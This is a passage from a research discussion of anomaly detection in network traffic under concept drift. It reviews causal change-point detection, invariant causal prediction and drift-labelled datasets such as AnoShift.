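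Using only recent periods would keep the new relation but give less evidence that it is stable. Lopez-Paz suggests using unrelated groups of users as environments instead. For network traffic, these could be several organisations observed at the same time. The Kyoto data cannot provide such groups for normal traffic, all of which comes from one server.

The masked model's results are another reason for caution. The model already evaluates a record by how well its features predict one another, yet it scored only 28.2% on the far years. This failure does not rule out the proposal, because the model did not test which relations were stable from year to year. But it shows that a detector can use relations between features and still fail badly under drift.

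### Methods that monitor relations

The closest existing method comes from statistics. Huang, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization*, look for times when a target variable starts to depend differently on its causes. They test every subset of the candidate variables, as invariant causal prediction does, but raise an alarm only if no subset keeps the same regression weights and noise. A shift in the inputs may change the regression on all the variables without causing an alarm, as long as the regression on the direct causes stays the same. If each subset's test has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, so does the combined test.

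Hidden variables can still cause a false alarm. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a hidden variable $H$ affects $X$, and $Y$ equals $X + H$ plus noise. When $H$ stops affecting $X$, the equation for $Y$ does not change, but the regression weight on $X$ drops from 1.67 to 1 and the method reports a change. Huang and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

The choice of periods also affects which changes are visible. In an example from *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017), the residuals rise with a predictor in the first 100 observations and fall with it in the next 100. Splitting the data at that point reveals the change, which pooling all 200 observations can hide.

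Drifting inputs also make it hard to estimate a relation reliably. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, simulated data streams in which they could change one causal equation at a time. When they changed only the distribution of the initial inputs, their estimate of how the label depended on the features moved, even though every equation linking causes to effects stayed the same. This is probably because they fitted a simple model to short stretches of data, and such a model can change when the inputs move to another part of a curved relation. Barboza and colleagues also warn that methods that monitor correlations between features can raise false alarms when a common cause of those features changes.

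*Causality-informed Anomaly Detection in Partially Observable Sensor Networks* (2025) reports that, in simulated sensor data, a detector that used causal information consistently raised alarms sooner than one that did not. However, the detector tested for changes in averages, not for broken relations.

Prior knowledge can supply relations that are less likely to break when nothing is wrong. *INVARLLM* (2024) uses a language model to propose physical relations between the parts of an industrial system, then checks them against data. There is a physical reason to expect a relation based on the flow of water through a pump to persist, whereas one found only in five years of network records may depend on the software in use at the time.

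Testing whether such alarms can separate drift from novelty requires data in which both are labelled. AnoShift labels the attacks but not the harmless changes. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) uses traffic recordings with separate labels for anomalies and drift, which would allow a more direct test.
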